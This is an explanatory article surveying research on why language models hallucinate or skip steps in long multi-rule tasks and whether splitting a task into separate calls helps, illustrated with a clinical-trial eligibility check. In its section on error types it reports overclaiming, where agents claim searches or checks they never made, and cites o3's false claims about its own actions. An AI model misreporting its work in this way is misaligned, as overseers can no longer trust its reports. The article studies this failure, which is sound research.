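# Hallucinated and omitted steps in long single-prompt reasoning, and what splitting the task changes

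## What are hallucinated and omitted steps, and what does it mean to split a task?

A language model working through a task with many parts can hallucinate a step, by stating a fact that has no basis or reporting a check it never made. It can also omit a step, by skipping a requirement without saying so. These errors matter most in work like auditing files or screening patients, where one bad step can make the whole answer wrong. Developers often try to prevent them by splitting the task, which means sending the model several shorter prompts instead of one long one and combining the answers.

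A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It produces its output one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and 1,000 English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026, *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*). A call is one prompt to the model and the response it returns. The context is all the text available to the model during that call, including what it has written so far, and the context window is the maximum length of the context. A new call starts without the text of earlier ones unless the surrounding software supplies it again.

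Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers use the number of these reasoning tokens as a measure of effort. The steps can improve the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, told to give only the number, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at 1. But models produce written reasoning by the same process of prediction as any other output, so a step can be wrong or can describe work the model never did.

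The definitions below all use one example. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a patient can enter a clinical trial with 13 eligibility rules, a task that researchers have also used in a trial-matching experiment. Each rule, or criterion, is one requirement that the model must check. The patient's record consists of ten notes from different visits, about 6,000 words in all, and the patient must meet all 13 criteria to qualify.

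### Four kinds of error

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood that the model states with confidence. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source document, and extrinsic ones, which add content that nobody can verify against it. *HAD*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), uses a broader definition with 11 types, covering both factual errors and departures from the instructions or the input. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses a narrower definition that judges hallucination only against the evidence the model was supposed to use, and treats factuality as a separate concept that requires an outside authority to judge.

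For tasks with many steps, it is more useful to sort errors by what a reader must consult to find them.

A reader can detect a false statement about the world only by checking it against outside knowledge. Suppose rule 5 requires a raised level of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and the record gives 1.9 milligrams per decilitre. If the model writes that the normal range extends to 3, it will reject the patient despite having read the record correctly. To find the mistake, a reader needs a medical reference book as well as the record.

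A statement that contradicts the input is easier to find. If the model writes that the patient's creatinine was 0.9 when the record gives a different value, a reader can quickly check the record and see the error. Xu and colleagues describe a related category, baseless information, which is a detail that the input does not support, such as daily aspirin use when the record never mentions aspirin. They count it as an error only when the task requires strict adherence to the input, as this one does.

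The model can also report a step that it did not carry out. For example, it may write that it searched all ten notes for a heart attack and found none, when it opened only seven. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call this overclaiming. They study it in agents, systems in which a model takes actions such as opening files over many steps, and they distinguish it from hallucination because the evidence against the statement is in the agent's own log of actions. Their definition does not depend on the model's intent or the quality of the result. Even if the patient never had a heart attack, the report of a full search is still false. The definition is harder to apply when the whole record is in the prompt and the model has no tools, because there is no log of actions. A statement like "I double-checked rule 7" can then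 be checked against little except the model's written reasoning.

Finally, the model can leave out a required step. It returns 12 verdicts and nothing on rule 9. Every sentence in the output may be true, so a reader can find the error only by comparing the output with the list of rules. The consequences depend heavily on what the model writes about the gap. Smyth and colleagues sort incomplete file reviews into those that admit the gap, those that do not mention it and those that claim full coverage. If the response states that rule 9 remains open, the hospital loses a few minutes. If it skips rule 9 and concludes that the patient meets all 13 rules, it makes a false report as well as omitting a step.

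Two plainer words cut across these disputes over terms. Fabrication is content stated as fact or as work done that neither the input nor the world supports, and an omission is a required step, fact or criterion that is absent from the output. (Smyth and colleagues use "omission" more narrowly, for a gap that the final response fails to disclose.)

### Intent hallucination

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) introduced the term "intent hallucination" for a response that omits part of a query or misinterprets it, which includes responding to parts the user never supplied. The response is judged against the request, so it can contain an intent hallucination even if everything in it is true. For example, a model that is asked for 13 verdicts and gives only 12, all correct, has omitted part of the query without stating anything false.

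Hao and colleagues make the idea precise by breaking a query *q* into a set of constraints, *C*(*q*) = {*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ}, each a short statement of one thing the response must do. An ideal response depends on exactly that set. In an intent-hallucinated response, the model answers as if it had received a different set, with some constraint missing or replaced. One of their examples asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the globe, and GPT-4o drops the constraint "from Spain" by including Magellan, who was born in Portugal. In another, the user asks for a summary of an article but attaches none, and the model summarises an article it made up.

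Both forms can occur in the patient example. Suppose rule 3 requires a heart attack within the past six months. A model that answers yes because of a heart attack four years ago has described the patient's history correctly but omitted the time limit. So an omission can leave out part of a rule as well as a whole rule. Misinterpretation would occur if the prompt referred to a laboratory report that nobody had attached and the model assessed the patient's results anyway.

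Xu and colleagues also count omission as hallucination. They treat details missing from the output as an error of faithfulness when the task calls for a complete account of the input. Their definition concerns the source document, whereas the definition above concerns the request. The altered set of constraints describes well what went wrong in a response, but researchers infer it from the output, and it does not show at what point in the model's processing the time limit disappeared.

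### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that training and grading both favour guessing over admitting ignorance. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. Any such model can also classify statements as valid or invalid, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated and that there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even when the data contain no mistakes. Later training could correct this, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing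 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, by a tenth of a point. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, proposes stating the scoring rule in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

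Hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can abstain, as OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out. In the patient example, abstaining would mean writing "not documented" for a rule that the record does not address. That response would count as wrong under an answer key that accepts only yes or no.

The argument applies better to invented facts than to skipped or falsely reported steps, because it depends only on whether a response is correct, wrong or an abstention, and not on how the model reached it. Smyth and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for overclaiming, which is that training may reward work that looks finished without reliably distinguishing it from work that is finished. They did not test whether this causes overclaiming, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked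 successful.

### One call or several

In a single call, the model gets the whole task in one prompt and completes it in one response. A pipeline splits the task over several calls and passes on or combines their outputs. A prompt that tells the model to make a plan and then work through the 13 rules under 13 headings is still a single call. When the model reaches rule 9, its context still holds the entire record, the other 12 rules and its own verdicts on rules 1 to 8, and nothing outside the model guarantees that it will write a ninth heading. If rule 9 has its own call, the model sees only the record and that rule. Ordinary program code makes the call, so the model cannot skip it, although it can still answer badly.

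The text the model receives in each call matters more here than the number of calls. A doctor who types 13 questions into one chat makes 13 calls, but each call normally includes the conversation so far, so a mistake about rule 2 is still in the context when the model reaches rule 9. Kalai and colleagues use a small pipeline that keeps the answers separate. They have a model answer a question twice, independently, then give it the question and both answers in a further call and ask whether the answers agree. If they don't, the system abstains. If one call had produced both answers in sequence, the model would have written the second with the first in its context, and agreement between them would mean much less.

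Separate calls also repeat text. At 1,300 tokens per 1,000 words, the patient record is about 7,800 tokens. Thirteen calls that each include the full record use about 101,000 input tokens, not counting the rules.

### Four ways to split

Splitting by criterion gives each call the whole record and one rule. The results are simple to combine, since the patient qualifies only if all 13 verdicts are favourable. Hao and colleagues grade responses similarly. Their scorer breaks a query into its constraints, gives each a yes-or-no verdict, and reports the weighted share that the response satisfies on a scale from 0 to 10. This becomes fully a split by criterion when each verdict has its own call. An average would not suit the trial, because a patient who meets 12 of 13 rules is ineligible but would score 9.2 with equal weights, which Hao and colleagues would read as strong adherence.

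A developer can instead divide the input, so that each call receives all 13 rules and one of the ten notes. Agents do something similar when they hand parts of a job to subagents, which are additional model sessions that report back to the main one. In one experiment, Smyth and colleagues instructed agents to delegate substantial portions of a file review this way and then synthesise the findings. Synthesising takes more care than adding up verdicts, because a note that does not mention a heart attack is no evidence that the patient never had one, and the event may be in one note and its date in another. A developer can also divide both ways at once, which here would mean 130 calls with one rule and one note each.

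Splitting by successive step assigns a different kind of work to each call. One call extracts the diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values with their dates, the next compares them with the rules, and the last writes the decision. The later calls depend on the earlier ones and may not receive the record itself. Hao and colleagues extract constraints in a similar sequence. The model first establishes that the query holds enough information, then identifies its subject, action and context, and then turns these into constraints. A single call can also carry out several steps. Xu and colleagues trained models to classify a hallucination, locate it in the text and correct it, all within one call.

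When a task is split by claim, one call drafts the 13 verdicts with reasons, and separate calls then compare each statement in the draft, such as "creatinine was 1.9 in March", with the record. Hao and colleagues describe an earlier method of this type, by Min and colleagues (2023), which checks the individual facts in each sentence against a reliable source such as Wikipedia. This kind of checking is suited to finding fabrications because it starts from what the draft contains. If the draft skips rule 9, there is no claim to check, and the omission will go unnoticed unless someone also compares the draft with the list of rules.

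## What happens when one prompt asks for many things at once?

Suppose a model judges each rule correctly with probability *p*, and its errors on different rules are independent. The probability that it judges all *n* rules correctly is then *p*ⁿ. A model that is right on 98% of individual rules would get all 13 rules of the clinical trial right for 77% of patients. That figure falls to 67% with 20 rules and to 20% with 80. To get all 13 right for 95% of patients, the model would have to be right on 99.6% of individual rules.

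This arithmetic explains why long lists are risky, but not why splitting them would help. If *p* stays at 98% however many rules are in the prompt, 13 separate calls will also get every verdict right for only 77% of patients, and they will cost more. Splitting can raise that figure only if sharing a prompt lowers *p*. With the same *p*, the single call would even do better if its errors clustered in the same responses, because more of the other responses would be perfect. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities if it reports both the share of individual rules that the model follows and the share of responses that follow every rule.

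### Lists of rules

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with one to ten instructions attached to each. The instructions concerned form, such as letter case, length or words to include, and program code checked whether the models followed each one. The tasks stayed the same as the number of instructions grew, so differences in topic could not explain the results. GPT-4o followed every instruction in 57% of responses when given five instructions and 21% when given ten.

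Part of this drop occurred because GPT-4o followed each instruction less reliably when it was given nine others. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that, in the same experiment, GPT-4o followed an instruction 94% of the time when it was the only one and 85% of the time when it was one of ten. If the rate had stayed at 94%, independent errors would have left 54% of the ten-instruction responses perfect. At 85%, they would leave 20%, close to the 21% that Harada and colleagues observed, so errors within a response were roughly independent.

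Using a single value of *p* is a simplification because some rules are much harder to follow than others. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden keywords in 99.6% of cases, avoided unsubstantiated superlatives in 75% and stayed within a set reading-ease range in 60%. If errors are independent, 96% of responses would follow ten rules as easy as the keyword rule, but only 45% would follow both the superlatives rule and the reading-ease rule.

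The measured decline also depends on how responses are graded. When Harada and colleagues checked responses with program code, the pass rate fell from 57% with five instructions to 21% with ten. When GPT-4o judged the responses instead, the rate fell only from 82% to 66%, so a developer relying on it would have underestimated the decline.

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on their benchmark, IFScale, running each model five times at every list length. IFScale asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, and a program searches the report for each one. The results showed three patterns. The strongest reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy at a steady rate. GPT-4o and several smaller models dropped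 steeply at first and then levelled off at 7% to 15% accuracy. At 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues also counted omitted words separately from altered ones. If the list required "accountability" and the report contained only "accountable", they counted that as an alteration. With short lists, many models made the two errors about equally often, but with long lists, most errors were omissions. At 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it altered. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini kept a lower ratio of omissions to alterations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose ratio fell as the list grew.

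Newer models have much higher limits. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun of IFScale in May 2026. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, first tested three of the 2025 models and got curves similar to the original ones. New models included all 500 words, so Arize built a vocabulary of 10,000 to find where they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, though at 5,000 it still missed about 50 words.

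The types of failure also changed. With more than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a note that the request was impractical, which at least disclosed the omission.

### How fast perfect responses disappear

A rule to include a word is easy to follow, because the model can usually add a sentence to fit it in. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested more restrictive rules. Five models wrote short essays under lists of 10 to 160 rules, with 160 essays per model at each list length. Every list included the same five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. A program counted an essay as perfect only if it broke no rule.

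The table gives Eliav's results for up to 80 rules. The figures in brackets are the rates expected if errors were independent, calculated from each model's rate at ten rules. For example, if Claude Sonnet 5 satisfies ten rules together 93.8% of the time, its expected rate for 20 rules is 0.938² = 88%.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% (88%) | 24% (77%) | 0% (60%) |
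| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% (84%) | 31% (71%) | 2% (51%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% (72%) | 12% (52%) | 0% (27%) |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% (53%) | 10% (28%) | 0% (8%) |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% (35%) | 9% (12%) | 1% (1%) |

With 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote three perfect essays out of 160, Qwen 27B wrote one, and the other models wrote none. With 120 rules, no model wrote any. Only Qwen 27B stayed close to the prediction, while the other four fell well below it by 40 rules. The gap is probably larger than the table suggests, because half of the rules in the ten-rule prompts were the fixed ones, which Eliav considers harder, and the longer lists added only rules about words. If errors were independent, the models should therefore have written more perfect essays than the figures in brackets.

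Part of Gemini's decline has a different cause. When Eliav presented 40 or more rules as prose or in a table, Gemini often returned no essay, only a fragment of what looked like an internal check of the rules. The other models did not have this problem, and the format of the list made little difference for them.

Claude Sonnet 5 could not satisfy 80 rules in July, although other new models had satisfied 500 in May. The two tests used different rules as well as different models. Arize's reports only had to contain certain words, while Eliav's essays also had to avoid certain words and stay within a fixed length. Every required word takes up part of that length, so each new rule makes the others harder to satisfy, even for a perfectly careful writer.

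Models can also fail on practical prompts with far fewer rules. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected agent instructions that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, close to the 13 rules in the patient example. According to Kutomanov's review, the best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. *AGENTIF* recommends exploring shorter instructions for separate sub-tasks.

### Measuring load without conflicts between rules

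Kutomanov argues that most of these experiments cannot show how much of the decline is due to the model, because all the rules apply to the same text. Harada and colleagues excluded combinations of rules that contradict each other, but compatible rules can still interfere. In their programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 79 characters in 97% of cases when that was the only style rule, and in 2% when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. The models may have lost track of the rule, or the other rules may have made it much harder to follow.

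To remove this ambiguity, Kutomanov built a task in which the rules cannot interfere with each other. The model receives a meaningless list of words and rules of the form "replace this word with that one", and must copy the list with the replacements made. Each rule affects only its own word, and a program can compute the correct output. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, 2,958 such requests with between 1 and 256 rules each, for a total of 642,430 replacements to check.

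Accuracy still fell as the list of rules grew. With other conditions held constant, each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of a correct replacement by about 0.65, so a 95% chance of a correct replacement would fall to about 92.5%. The share of words that needed replacing mattered more. With eight rules, the model got about half of the replacements right when the text had eight distinct words and nearly all of them right when it had 64, even though the second text was longer.

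Kutomanov summarises the results as an "instruction capacity" of about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, or 18 to 19 rules when every word needs replacing. These numbers come from estimating how much each additional rule lowers the log-odds of a correct replacement, then adding up the losses from all the rules until the total would bring accuracy down to 95%. By the same fitted equations, any single replacement from a list of 37 rules would still be right almost every time under the easiest conditions. The capacity is therefore better understood as an index for comparing models than as the list length at which one rule in 20 fails. It has so far been calculated for only one old model, and Kutomanov warns that larger models may follow different laws.

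GPT-4o mini also lost its place in the text in 34% of requests and skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early. The number of rules had no effect on how often this happened once Kutomanov accounted for the length of the text and the share of words to replace.

### Does the order of the rules matter?

Evidence is mixed on whether models follow the start of a list more reliably than the end, which would be a reason for developers to put the most important rules first. Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave models lists of words and compared errors in the last third of each list with errors in the first third. In short lists there was almost no difference. The gap was largest at around 150 to 200 words, where models made more errors in the last third. Above 300 words it shrank, because the models were by then missing words throughout the list.

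Kutomanov found a steadier effect in GPT-4o mini. Accuracy fell almost not at all over the first eight rules, but the odds of a correct replacement for rules 65 to 128 were about a third of those for the first rule. Accuracy did not recover at the end of the list, even though the last rules were closest to the text.

Other results on the order and placement of instructions are mixed. Kutomanov reviews an earlier experiment with lists of 3 to 20 required words, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured words near the start while Llama 3 8B favoured words near the end. In another experiment, models did best when the constraints ran from hardest to easiest. Eliav moved all the rules from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to the user's message. With 160 rules, the share followed rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.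 The move made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5.

List length explains some of the disagreement. IFScale found only a small effect at low counts, and Kutomanov found that the first eight rules do almost no harm. Both results suggest that order should matter little for a list of 13. But the experiment with 3 to 20 words found a bias in short lists too, and the direction of that bias depended on the model. No single ordering is safe for every model, so a developer would have to test orderings on the model in use.

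Repeating the rules may help more than reordering them. In an experiment with conversations of up to 20 turns, also reviewed by Kutomanov, the share of requirements that models met rose by 22.3 percentage points when the researchers repeated all the requirements at the end of the input. This suggests that some of the failures occurred because the models missed requirements scattered across the conversation, not because they were unable to meet them.

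### When solvable tasks share a prompt

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested directly whether a model can still solve a task when unrelated tasks share the prompt. They used eight sets of questions, including GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. For each model they kept only the questions that it had answered correctly in three out of three attempts on its own. They then joined 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions in one prompt, left the wording unchanged, and graded each answer separately. (They left out prompts of 20 for GPQA-Diamond and for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, because these overflowed the context window.)

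A model that solves a question 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right in all three attempts, so three correct answers do not prove that it always solves the question. Li and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on single questions again in new runs and used the result as the baseline for the joined prompts. Without the new runs, questions that had passed by luck would have made joining look more harmful than it was.

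On GPQA-Diamond, every model's accuracy fell when questions were grouped in one prompt. If errors were independent and *p* did not change, accuracy on each question would have stayed the same. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points at ten questions, and small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 lost the most. Even a 7-point loss matters when every answer has to be right, because a model whose accuracy falls from 100% to 93% on each of ten questions will get all ten right only 48% of the time if its errors are independent.

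The loss was much smaller when Li and colleagues used GPQA-Diamond without selecting questions. Joining them six at a time lowered Claude Opus 5's accuracy from 89.5% to 88.7%. The groups were smaller, and the full set includes questions that the model often gets wrong even when they are asked separately. Accuracy on those questions can rise by chance, but on questions that the model already solves reliably, it can fall and can hardly rise. The 7-point loss therefore describes the risk to work that the model can do well, rather than the average effect of joining questions.

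Lack of space in the context window does not explain the losses. With ten questions per prompt, responses on GPQA-Diamond averaged 8,900 tokens, about 8% of what the models could have written. Fewer than 1% of responses reached the limit in most of the question sets, though about 5% did on AIME. The grading program could not read another 11% or so of the AIME responses, mostly because the model had omitted answers to some of the questions. Li and colleagues count these responses as failures to solve the group of questions.

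### Less reasoning for each task

Li and colleagues trace the losses to the amount of reasoning that each question receives. They labelled the questions Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the models to write the label whenever they turned to a question. By counting the tokens after each label, they could measure how much reasoning went to each one. Let *T*(*k*) be the number of reasoning tokens that a question receives in a prompt with *k* questions. The results approximately follow a power law:

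*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) ≈ *k*ᵐ

The median *m* was −0.54, which means that with three questions in the prompt, each gets about 55% of the reasoning it would get alone. The share falls to about 29% with ten questions and about 20% with 20, even though the prompt contains no instruction to reason less. Total reasoning still grows, but ten questions together get only 2.9 times as much as one.

The exponent ranged from −0.88 to −0.04 across models and question sets. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the seven open-weight models, the median was −0.15, which would leave each of ten questions with 71% of its usual reasoning. Li and colleagues did not fit the law for Claude Opus 5, but its total output per question fell by 18% when they put six GPQA-Diamond questions in one prompt, compared with 36% to 81% for the open-weight models. The 29% figure is therefore a typical result for a group of mostly small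 models, and the strongest models may cut their reasoning much less.

Response times in IFScale also suggest that models differ. When the list grew from 10 words to 250, o3 took about 8 times as long to respond, or about a third as much time per word, while o4-mini took 35 times as long, or more time per word. Response time is only a rough measure of reasoning, since it includes the time taken to write the report.

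### Why long tasks fail first

The power law applies about equally to short and long tasks, so it does not by itself explain why some fail and others succeed. Li and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how much reasoning a task can lose before the model gets it wrong. For example, a model might normally spend 1,500 tokens on a question that needs only 300. In a group of ten questions, it would spend about 430 on that question, which is still enough. If another question normally takes 6,000 tokens and needs 4,000, the model would spend about 1,700 on it and get it wrong, although both questions lost the same proportion.

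Measurements by Li and colleagues fit this account. They sorted questions by how much reasoning the model used when it answered each one alone. In most cases, as reasoning shrank, accuracy fell much more on the fifth of questions that had used the most reasoning than on the fifth that had used the least. Li and colleagues call questions that fail in this way fragile.

Longer questions might simply be more sensitive to distraction, so Li and colleagues also gave the model one question alone and cut off its reasoning at about the length it had reached in a group. Accuracy fell again, most of all on the longest questions, which shows that a shortage of reasoning is enough to produce the pattern. The drop was larger than in the groups, probably because a sudden cut does more damage than a shorter plan. The experiment does not explain why models shorten their reasoning when they see several questions.

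Training affects how much the shortened reasoning hurts accuracy. Li and colleagues compared three successive training stages of one model, OLMo 3 7B. The model shortened its reasoning by similar amounts at every stage, but it lost much less accuracy after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The amount of reasoning a model cuts is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses.

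In groups of 20 mathematics problems, most models used fewer tokens on the later problems and lost more accuracy on them. Qwen3.8 27B showed neither effect. Developers using models with this bias could put the hardest problems first, although a separate call for each would let the model use even more tokens on it.

In the patient example, checking that someone is over 18 takes little reasoning. A rule that excludes anyone who had a heart attack within six months of stopping a certain drug requires the model to find two dates in different notes and compare them. If one call covers all 13 rules, accuracy should drop first on the rule about the two dates. But Li and colleagues combined only independent questions of the same type, while the hospital's rules all concern one record. Some of what the model works out from that record may help with several rules, which would make a shared call less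 harmful than their results suggest.

### When sharing a prompt helps

Combining easy questions does not reduce accuracy in the same way, and for some it improves accuracy. Li and colleagues tested one-word factual questions, such as the capital of a country, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take a few steps of common sense. When they put six StrategyQA questions in each prompt, average accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and output tokens per question fell by 68%. One small model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, improved from 58.9% to 65.6%.

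The likely explanation is that models sometimes reason too much. On an easy question, extra steps add little and can lead the model away from a correct first answer. Li and colleagues link their result to work by Srivastava and colleagues (2026), who argue that putting several questions in one prompt suppresses this overthinking. Reasoning less can therefore help with easy questions but cause errors on hard ones.

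Grouping also has risks unrelated to reasoning. One small model's accuracy on the factual questions fell from 81.5% to 28.6% when they were asked in groups of six, mostly because the model stopped following the required answer format, so the grading program could not read its responses.

These results support splitting a task selectively. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy each question lost in groups of different sizes, then put the questions that lost little in large groups and the others in small groups or alone. On average across every question set except AIME, this used 43% fewer output tokens than asking each question separately, with no loss of accuracy. Almost all AIME problems lost too much accuracy to be grouped. Randomly grouping questions in sixes saved more tokens but lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by an average of 10.5 points. With Claude Opus 5, the selective method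 saved 24% of output tokens on GPQA-Diamond and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

The method depends on knowing in advance which questions are fragile. Each model tended to fail on the same questions in groups of different sizes, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between models was only 0.24, so a grouping that works for one model may not work for another. Li and colleagues also tried to predict fragility from the wording of a question, which would avoid repeated testing. For the open-weight models, this saved 31% of tokens and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any set of questions. For Claude Opus 5, it saved almost no tokens and lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points.

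## Does sheer length make a model reason worse or invent more?

Giving each eligibility rule its own call reduces the number of tasks in a prompt, but the patient's record stays just as long. If long inputs cause errors by themselves, splitting by criterion will not prevent them. (Giving each call only a portion of the record would shorten the input, though it can separate facts that belong together.)

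A long patient record could lead a model to make three different errors, and length does not affect them equally. The model could fail to find the patient's creatinine result, find it but reason about it wrongly, or invent a value when nobody had measured creatinine.

### Finding the right text

Eliav tested recall with the Book of Veyra, a computer-generated reference work on 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. Because a program invented every name, no model could have learned the answers in training. Eliav gave five models portions of the book, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and asked for single facts such as the name of a star. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

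Errors became common only in longer portions, and they depended on layout as well as length. With about 2,200 entries, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 87% of questions correctly when the facts were in prose or tables, but only 38% when they were plain lines without markup. The plain version was the shortest, at 94,000 tokens against 128,000 for tables, so token count cannot explain the difference. In the longest portion, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87% depending on the layout, and Gemini 3.5 Flash between 93% and 100%.

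The position of a fact can matter in much shorter inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of outputs, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, a range that includes the length of the patient record. All three models lost accuracy as the text grew, and they did worst when the evidence was near the middle.

Finding one fact is also much easier than combining several. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B found a fact at a fixed position every time, at lengths up to 28,000 tokens, but was only about 30% accurate at following a variable through six steps at 16,000 tokens. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that recall changed little between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while accuracy fell steadily on tasks that required tracking a series of changes, where one missed step makes the final answer wrong.

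### Reasoning with text the model has found

A model that fails such a task may have missed one of the facts, or it may have found them all and reasoned badly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They took short problems that models usually solve and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the facts at the start of the prompt and the question at the end. The tasks included arithmetic word problems, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run, the models had to recite the facts and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure.

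With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without padding. Its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24 percentage points.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and the similarly small Mistral 7B lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 on the sums. When they moved the facts to the end of the prompt, directly before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

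In the strictest version, the researchers masked the padding so that the model could use only the words in the original short prompt. But the masked tokens still occupied positions, so the facts and the question remained 30,000 positions apart. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on the sums and from 86% to 67% on the arithmetic word problems. Du and colleagues connect these losses to earlier work on position biases that models acquire in training.

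The evidence is much weaker for larger models. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task with blank padding, and Gemini 2.0 did better on the arithmetic problems with padding than without it. Claude appears to have lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions, but the published table gives it identical figures on two other tasks, which suggests a mistake in the data. Du and colleagues did not test whether these larger models could recite the text, because the models sometimes refused, so the claim about perfect retrieval rests on two small models.

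*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the claim that length alone makes models perform worse. It confirms that blank padding lowers accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but finds that neutral text does no harm when the task is to retrieve a fact. It also reproduces the drop with masked padding, but this result fails a control with visible padding. The paper argues that long texts cause errors because they contain more competing statements, which draw the model's attention away from the right one.

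Thousands of blank spaces are unlike an ordinary document, so they may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to length. But both findings could be correct, because the result for neutral text concerns retrieval, while Du and colleagues studied what happens after retrieval succeeds.

The patient record may contain creatinine results from several visits. If competing statements cause most of the errors, removing outdated results will help more than removing unrelated pages.

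Du and colleagues also tested what amounts to a two-call pipeline. In the first call, the model recites the relevant facts from the long prompt. The second call receives only those facts and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 36% to 67%. It also raised accuracy from 71% to 76% without padding, so part of the gain is unrelated to length.

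GPT-4o gained less, at most 4 points on questions from RULER, a set of long-context tests. The method depends on the first call reciting everything the second one needs. The small models often failed to do this on RULER and scored lower than when they answered directly.

Newer models can handle much longer inputs, but only if the task is easy enough. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested nine model configurations, including versions of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did well at first, but all of them got sharply worse as the tasks became harder. Developers have since released stronger models, which may fail at a different level of difficulty.

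### When the text does not contain the answer

To measure how often models invent answers, researchers need questions whose answers are certain to be missing. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced RIKER, a test that starts from a database of invented facts. A program uses the database to fill in templates for leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same people and properties recur across the documents, as they would in a real company.

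Some RIKER questions are about people or companies that are not in the documents. Others are about a detail that one document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The right answer is "unknown" or "not applicable", and the scoring program counts any specific answer as a fabrication.

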